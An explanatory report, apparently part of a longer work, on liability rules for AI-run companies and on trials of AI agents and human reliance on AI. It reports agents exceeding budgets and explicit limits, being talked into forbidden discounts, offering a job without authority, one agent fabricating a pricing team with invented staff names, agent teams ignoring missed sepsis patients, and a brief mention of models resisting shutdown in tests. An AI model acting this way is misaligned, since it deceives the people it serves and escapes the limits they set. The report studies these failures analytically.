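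The Tin Council's creditors were mostly banks and metal traders, who could have asked the governments for guarantees before lending or selling. The warehouse's neighbours had no such chance, so the objection is even stronger for accidents. The objection is weaker if the robot has plenty of money or insurance. A separate legal person can pay its victims as reliably as its maker could, if the law makes someone put in enough money and leave it there.

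### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated, may be the first place to try companies run by AI. Its corporations must have human directors. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would let an AI agent manage a new kind of entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). The company, rather than the agent, would be the legal person, and it could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

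Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the case for the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that agents will trade whether or not the law allows for it, and that a legal entity gives injured people someone to sue. If the United States provides no such entity, they expect this trade to move offshore or to anonymous networks that courts cannot reach.

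Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member. During the test, the member would have to be a Delaware company or similar entity. If the member ceased to exist and nobody replaced it, the AIC would dissolve, so unlike the newsletter in Fagan's example, it could not carry on without an owner. If the AIC lost its agent, for instance because a laboratory withdrew the model, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

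The member would have to put in enough cash, or investments that are nearly as safe, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", meaning it can pay its debts as they fall due and has enough capital for its kind of business. Its assets would also have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or similar investments. The AIC could not pay profits to its member if this would leave it unable to meet these requirements.

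The agent would have to document every action in a signed record. Officials could inspect the records, and the member would have to keep them for at least two years after leaving the programme. But *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that many records submitted to regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Journalists and researchers might therefore learn little from the test beyond what the state chose to publish.

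The test programme would last 30 months, and each company would have 24 months to complete its test. A committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court would choose the companies and could exempt them from particular state rules. AICs could test their services only on businesses and other organisations, not on consumers. They would have to warn these customers that the test is temporary, that the state does not endorse it and that the owner has limited liability. People outside the deal, such as the warehouse's neighbours, would get no warning.

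### How far the liability shield goes

A member would not owe an AIC's debts just because it was the member. A supporter quoted by Spotlight Delaware says any limited liability company works this way. But the member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, including violations it should have known about, or if it knowingly or carelessly let the AIC do business outside its stated purpose. The member would also remain liable for its own negligence, so a court could still hold the warehouse's owner liable for ignoring a week of ammonia alarms.

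The Delaware General Assembly's draft would also give injured people some help with proof. It contains presumptions that the AIC knows whatever its agent has stored or can work out from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. In *Quoine*, the court looked instead at what a human programmer knew. The presumptions would help the warehouse's neighbours win a case against the AIC, but would not help them collect more money than the AIC has.

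It is unclear whether creditors could get more from the member. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million causes a leak that does $10 million in damage. On a literal reading, the member must then put in more than $9 million, which would leave little of the limited liability that the draft promises. A court might instead limit the duty to what the business needed before the accident. Even on the literal reading, a member that was itself a company with few assets might be unable to pay, although applicants must prove when they apply that they are adequately capitalized.

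In *Alternative Entities*, Jenkins (2026) mentions that the legal scholar Ann Lipton has also questioned whether the shield would work. He asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Other critics doubt that Delaware needs a shield. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes the law professor David Hoffman calling the plan "a solution in search of a problem". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to block liability.

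TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October. Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. Delaware has a financial interest in the plan because corporate taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, roughly a third of the state's revenue. When WHYY asked whether the state was paying Norm Ai, Delaware's Department of State declined to answer.

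According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November. Legislators could consider it when they return in January, and it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it creates a tax.

### How much an owner needs to have at stake

A company's capital determines how much victims can recover and affects how careful its owner will be. In the warehouse example, the sensors cost $60,000 a year and prevent an average of $100,000 in harm, so society gains from them. But suppose the warehouse belongs to a company with $1 million, and its owner has no other liability. The owner can lose at most $1 million in a leak. The sensors cut the chance of a leak by one percentage point, which is worth only $10,000 a year to the owner, so a purely self-interested owner will not buy them.

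The owner breaks even when 1% of the company's capital equals the cost of the sensors:

0.01 × capital = $60,000, so capital = $6 million.

An owner with more than $6 million at stake buys the sensors, even though the company still could not pay for the whole leak. This assumes the company has to pay for a leak whether or not it was careful. If careful companies owed nothing and careless ones had to pay for every leak, buying the sensors would remove a 2% risk of losing the capital, and having $3 million at stake would be enough for the owner to buy them.

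Now suppose the business has ten similar warehouses, and the owner puts each into its own company with $600,000. The total capital is still $6 million, the total chance of a leak is still 2%, and sensors for all ten still cost $60,000. But a leak at one warehouse now costs the owner only $600,000, because the other nine companies are not liable for it.

| How the owner arranges the business | Most the owner can lose in one leak | Yearly value of the sensors to the owner | Does the owner buy them? |
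|---|---|---|---|
| One company with $1 million | $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| One company with $6 million | $6 million | $60,000 | Breaks even |
| Ten companies with $600,000 each | $600,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Ten companies with $600,000 each, all liable for one another's debts | $6 million | $60,000 | Breaks even |

Owners have long split up risky businesses, such as taxi fleets, in this way. But an AI-run company doesn't need human managers, so an owner could start another one almost for free. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that capital requirements for each entity therefore become ineffective. Zucca would add up liability across all entities under common control, as in the last row of the table.

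A regulator could instead require $6 million from every company, however small. The ten warehouses would then need $60 million in total. This would remove the advantage of splitting, but it would also keep out small businesses that could never cause a $10 million accident. The Delaware draft does not add together the capital of AICs that have the same owner. But it requires a separate application for each innovation, so the committee could turn down an owner who seemed to be splitting one business into several.

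Insurance could achieve the same result with less idle capital. If the law required $10 million of cover, an insurer would charge about $200,000 a year for a business without sensors and $100,000 for one with them, plus its own costs. The owner would save $100,000 by spending $60,000 on sensors, provided the insurer could check that they were there. According to a Technical.ly article on companies run by AI, businesses often require one another to carry liability insurance. But neighbours can't make that demand, and the Delaware draft allows but does not require AICs to buy insurance.

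### When one model runs many companies

Insurance works best when accidents are unrelated, so that premiums from many safe warehouses can pay for the leak at one. Zucca also argues that AI-run companies may share a model, so a single defect can cause harm at all of them at once. Suppose one model runs 1,000 warehouses with different owners, and a faulty update causes $10 million leaks at 100 of them on the same night. If each company has $6 million, the victims recover $600 million of their $1 billion in losses.

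If each warehouse held more capital, more of the victims would be paid, but this would do little to prevent the failure because only the developer can repair the model. Zucca argues that under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. Zucca calculates that, to take enough care, the developer would have to bear nearly all of the $400 million that the deployers cannot pay here, or the full $1 billion if nobody outside could observe its safety work.

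Zucca compares this with securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk so that it still cares whether the borrowers repay. Five per cent of the unpaid $400 million would be only $20 million. Investors can also demand a lower price for risky loans, but the warehouse's neighbours cannot set a price for the risk they carry.

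Ordinary solvency rules might not address this problem either. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. If a regulator applied that standard to AI developers, a developer whose only risk was a 0.2% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm would need no capital to cover it. Halving that chance would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year but would not reduce the developer's capital requirement.

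According to Legal Theory Blog's summary, Zucca proposes that developers should be liable for harm from defects in their models and hold enough capital to pay for it. The EU's new directive makes software developers liable for defective products but does not require them to hold capital or insurance. Delaware's draft neither makes developers liable nor requires them to hold capital. Its shield would not protect a laboratory that only supplied the model, but the neighbours would still have to win a claim against the laboratory under ordinary American law.

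## What trials of AI agents show about staying within instructions

Courts mostly treat an AI agent as its user's tool, so a user whose agent overspends will usually owe the money. This rule is easier to accept if agents reliably follow instructions. Researchers and companies have tested whether they do so by giving them budgets, customers and a shop to run.

An agent can go wrong in at least three ways. It may misunderstand what its user wants, for example by ordering a case of printer paper when the user needed one packet. It may break a limit it has understood, for example by noting a $500 budget and then spending $620. Or the other party to a deal may persuade it to abandon the limit, perhaps by insisting that every other customer pays more. An ordinary vending machine can misread a button or drop two cans, but it can't be persuaded to lower its price.

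### Agents that spent over budget

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that AI agents shopping for a phone exceeded the user's budget 10% of the time, and close to 20% when the budget was mid-range. These figures appear to come from an experiment in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), but the results in the paper are less alarming.

Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain with one another over 50 products, including electronics, cars and homes. They gave each buyer one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's estimated cost. They told each buyer more than once not to exceed its budget and to reject any deal it could not afford.

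No buyer overspent when its budget covered the retail price. Across all five budgets, the nine models overspent in 0.36% to 11.76% of negotiations, with an average of about 3.7%. Only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded 10%. It never overspent with the two largest budgets, so its rate across the other three must have been about 20% (5 × 11.76% ÷ 3 = 19.6%). The law firm's higher figure may therefore be right for the least reliable model on a tight budget, but not for agents in general. However, these rates include negotiations that ended without a deal, so the share of actual purchases that went over budget was higher.

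The spending limit was so explicit that the models probably did not misunderstand it, although a model may have lost track of the figure while bargaining. A prepaid card would prevent overspending with any model, because a payment above the limit would not go through. A more capable model might still overspend. OpenAI's o3, the strongest bargainer, did so in 2.73% of negotiations, compared with 0.36% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

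A card limit would not stop an agent from wasting money below the limit. The buying agents were told to keep their budgets private unless they had to reveal them, but many revealed them when the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their price towards the budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Buyers also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Someone who hopes to pay $450 for a phone but could manage $500 might do better to give the agent a budget of $450.

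### Agents that traded without asking

The bargaining in that experiment was simulated, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and for a week the agents posted offers and haggled in the company's messaging system. They made deals without human approval, which Anthropic says it does not recommend outside an experiment.

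Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and employees exchanged the goods traded in only one of them. In that version, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and on average employees rated the deals as fair.

In two of the other versions, each employee had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus. Opus sold the same item for $3.64 more than Haiku on average, a large difference when the median price was $12. One employee's broken folding bike went for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Employees did not notice when they had the worse agent, so they would have had no reason to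 replace it.

The agents followed instructions about style better than instructions about results. One employee asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it wrote its listings in that character. But telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had understood his taste very well, but it probably did not know he had that snowboard. A more capable model might ask better questions in the interview, but it still could not know about a snowboard that nobody mentioned. Asking him to confirm the purchase would have prevented the mistake, though it would have made the agent somewhat less convenient.

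The traders in this market were colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat one another, and the company running the trial also sells the models. The trial is therefore better evidence that agents can make sensible small trades than that they can resist a determined opponent.

### Shopkeepers that gave in to customers

Anthropic's employees put much more pressure on the agent in *Project Vend* (2025), which ran a small shop in their office. Anthropic set up the trial with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In the first phase, which lasted about a month, the agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit. It lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost.

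For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and improved the agent's tools. For instance, the agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock. Losing weeks became rare. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that both agents used the same model and so shared many weaknesses. A human manager is useful partly because they may spot what the shopkeeper misses.

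People still had to intervene. The two agents were ready to sign a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. Another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that many colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. It then announced that a human employee had become chief executive, and the organisers had to reverse the appointment.

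The onion contract and the job offer look like misunderstandings, since nobody had told the agents about the onion law and the shopkeeper agent did not understand what it was authorized to do. A more knowledgeable model would make fewer such mistakes. The false election result is a different kind of mistake, because avoiding it required the agent to doubt what a customer said, which is hard for a model trained to be helpful. Anthropic suspects this training caused many of the shop's problems, because the agents often behaved like a friend who wants to be nice.

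Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar behaviour in seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines' agents ran on six models, served more than 500 people and took over $14,000 in sales. They gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 during a "happy hour". It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. After someone questioned whether the business could survive this, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the happy-hour orders.

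Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal often got them to pursue it again. This suggests that they still had the instruction but gave it less weight than the customer they were serving. Customers at these companies tried to trick the agents every day, so the trial cannot show how often an agent would fail in an ordinary office. But an online shop would also attract people who try to trick its agent, and successful tricks would spread quickly. *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing one of the machines talked its agent into giving away the entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

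Checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the $1 truck, however persuasive the customer was. Refunds and special orders are harder to handle with a fixed rule, because the shopkeeper should sometimes say yes. The owner could send all such requests to a person, but each such rule makes the agent more like an ordinary vending machine and gives the owner more work.

Some of the agents' false statements are harder to explain as eagerness to sell. When an Andon Labs founder asked who set the prices, an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team. Asked for names, it wrote in its reasoning that it should "not fabricate real names", then gave four. It may have meant them as placeholders, but it presented them as staff. This is one of the clearest cases of an agent breaking a limit it had just stated, and a payment cap would not have prevented it.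 In tests, some models have also resisted being shut down, although Andon Labs saw no agent refuse shutdown or maintenance in its vending machines.

### An AI manager in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit, though SFist (2026) reports that the founders did not expect the shop to make much money.

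Luna, the shop's AI manager, chose the brand's name and look, the stock, the prices and the opening hours, and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asking "the Board" about problems such as a broken tool. The founders told Good Morning America that they only observed the hiring. Luna offered some applicants a job about three minutes into a call, and rejected people with strong computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in a shop. It also failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day.

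According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the AI manager, Luna, took months to recommend dismissing an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and instead gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

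Nobody had talked Luna out of its policy, and it could apply the policy once reminded. Better software could largely fix this, for example by counting late arrivals and showing Luna the rule after the third. The episode is weak evidence that an AI can manage staff by itself, because Andon Labs noticed the problem, raised it and made the final decision. Another employee told Pirate Wires that his manager was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

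Luna has no legal responsibility for the shop. Andon Labs employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so a worker would bring a wage complaint against the company. Andon Labs also obtained the permits and signed the three-year lease, which costs $7,500 a month, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. If the shop closes early, the landlord will seek the rent from Andon Labs.

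The shop lost about $13,000 in its early weeks and was still losing money in September. Losing money is not disobedience, since a shopkeeper can try hard to make a profit and fail. The losses also don't show that Luna is a worse manager than a person, because Andon Labs has no similar shop with a human manager, and a gift shop paying that rent might lose money whoever ran it.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona, whose mistakes are easier to classify. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A model that knew more about kitchens and had a list of this one's equipment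 would probably have avoided both purchases.

### Teams in which nobody checked the whole

Businesses increasingly divide work among several agents, and an agent that does its part correctly can still contribute to a bad result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers scored each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis.

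The instructions set two goals that conflict. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the average cost should stay at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. If the program treats *n* of the 100 patients, the cost goal requires

4,000*n* + 500(100 − *n*) ≤ 100,000, which means that *n* ≤ 14.

Even a perfect program could therefore treat only half of the 28 sepsis patients within the budget. To catch 27 of them, it would need to spend at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, with the information that a missed case is fatal.

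A single agent usually put more weight on catching sepsis. In the teams, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, or 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The difference was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

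Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave problems to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data. When they found that it was missing patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as outside their job. They were following their instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' work without permission could also cause trouble.

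No program could meet both goals, so the teams did not disobey. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard, but a hospital might choose differently. The teams' failure was that they could make such an important choice without any agent taking responsibility for it.

A more capable model would not necessarily solve this problem. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on another task. Letting the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coding agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program. That agent needs much more freedom than the others, so the user has to be especially careful about what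 it may do.

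## What experiments and surveys show about human reliance on AI

In the trials of AI agents, a person often had to catch the mistake, like the employee who knew that US law bans contracts to buy onions in advance. People can do this only if they keep the knowledge to spot mistakes and the habit of looking for them. Researchers have tested whether AI weakens either one, and whether people become attached to systems that talk to them.

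Many of their studies measure effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 SD would move an average student in a class of 100 from 50th place to about 38th.

### Doctors who looked for polyps with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on for some days' appointments and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations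 and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The clinics also carried out nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. The fall remained after an adjustment for patients' age and sex. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. Because AI usually raises detection, something other than lost skill may have lowered the rates.

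A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then dropped to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. But the ordinary experience they gained during the trial could have hidden a loss caused by using AI, and some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, without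 AI.

The two results may be compatible. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. If so, the AI affected the Polish doctors' attention more than their ability, and the risk is greatest in clinics that keep switching between working with and without AI.

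### Learning from an AI that gives the answers

People who are still learning have more to lose, because they may never acquire the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high school students, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some students practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version instructed to protect their learning, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, these students scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The version instructed to protect learning raised practice grades by 127% and removed most of the later harm. Both versions used the same model, so this is good evidence that an AI's instructions can affect how much people learn from it. The trial covered only four 90-minute sessions at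 one Turkish school, according to PsyPost.

Adults learning at work can also learn less when AI helps them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 programmers did two tasks using a software library none of them knew. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. They weren't significantly faster on average than the others, and they scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards, an effect of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

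Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

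Larger experiments suggest that the average harm from a single session may be small. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the AI had helped weak participants avoid exclusion. They fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, but in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

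These experiments lasted minutes or weeks. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues looked for effects over several years in 3.2 million records from a mathematics website (*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, 2026). They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they must solve on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In separate placement tests, students also became quicker at word problems, but only when unsupervised.

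In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 60% chance of getting one right would now have about a 53% chance. This estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, so the true fall could be very small or nearly twice as large. The researchers could not see who had used AI, but it is hard to think of another reason why students would hurry through only the problems a chatbot could solve, and only when unsupervised.

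### When AI help improves learning

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who could use ordinary chatbots scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though this gain could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also calculated an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments, so the studies that found harm are not typical.

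Study time may be one reason for the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups studied for about the same time, and the AI group spent more of it reading and searching. At home, a student can use AI to finish early, as the students on the mathematics website apparently did. A chatbot could therefore make each hour of study more useful but still leave students knowing less because they study for less time.

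The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), tested AI that teachers had adapted to their own courses. The researchers randomly assigned classes, with about 7,200 students in total, to use these designs either immediately or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 SD when they compared students. Most of the designs made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial is better evidence that well-designed AI improves on what students already use than that AI improves on no AI. The trial covered mainly applied science and mathematics courses and could not identify which designs worked best.

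*StudentBench* (2026) studied 2,383 students preparing for the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. Together with the Turkish trial, this result suggests that people lose skills when AI replaces their practice, not simply because they use AI.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. The agent's users built a better game more quickly but understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 SD. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, its users did not do much better than the others, even though they started from better code. They still preferred the agent. The study was small and had no group without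 AI. In it, beginners with the agent wrote code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it, so an employer couldn't tell from the finished work who could repair it.

### Accepting wrong advice

People who still have a skill may fail to use it when an AI offers an answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but still chose the right category only 46% of the time, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

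A chatbot's business advice can also mislead people. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave consultants a case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong because the answer depended on details in interview notes. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4. The researchers assigned the AI at random, so it very probably caused the difference. But they chose a case the AI would fail, so the result does not show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. On tasks the AI could do, it helped consultants work faster and produce better results.

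Better AI can make this problem worse by giving people less reason to check, but some designs help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people accepted wrong advice less often when they had to decide for themselves before seeing it, or had to ask for it, than when the AI only added an explanation. People liked these designs less, so a company that competes on customer satisfaction may not want to use them. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in maze experiments that explanations helped when they made an answer easier to check than to work out. An ordering agent could apply this finding by showing last month's order for 40 kettles beside this month's for 400. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking made them hand over less of it to AI assistants.

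### Attachment to chatbots

In the best-known trial of attachment to chatbots, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

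That finding is a correlation, because the participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, heavy use may make people lonely, or both. The random assignment does allow conclusions about the type of chatbot, but the effects of type were small and mixed. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Everybody in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't be used to determine whether having one makes people lonelier than having none.

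Other experiments have made that comparison over shorter periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. However, feeling better after a conversation doesn't rule out becoming dependent on the chatbot.

A later paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025), tested this possibility more directly by varying the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour in experiments with 3,532 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. Because the researchers controlled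 the model's behaviour, this is stronger evidence than the MIT trial that a developer's choices can create attachment. A developer that earns more from frequent users therefore has a reason to make those choices. Such attachment would also help to explain why some users protest when a company withdraws a model.

### How many people rely on AI, and what they think it is

Surveys show how common these habits are but seldom what causes them. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as 404 Media reported in November 2026. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but this does not show that AI made them lonely. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who use AI for company have probably not replaced all their friends with it.

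In another Gallup survey, from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. Neither figure measures dependence. An office worker who uses AI every day to tidy up emails could easily stop, while an accountant who uses it once a year for a tax return may not know how to complete one without it.

Many people also doubt that AI is only a tool, or will remain one. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of American adults conducted in 2021 and 2023 by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes towards nonhuman minds. In 2023, about one in five respondents thought that some existing AI was sentient, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect. But 69% supported a ban on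 developing sentient AI, so Bryson's rule against building moral subjects would have had majority support.

The share of people who attribute consciousness to AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of conscious experience, 67% gave it more than the lowest score. Someone who would answer "no" to a plain question about sentience may still hesitate to choose the lowest score on a scale. People who used ChatGPT more tended to attribute more experience to it, but they may have used it more because it already seemed humanlike. Kirk and colleagues' experiment provides some causal evidence, since people given the relationship-seeking models came to see them as more like a friend and less like a tool.

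### Older tools and AI that talks

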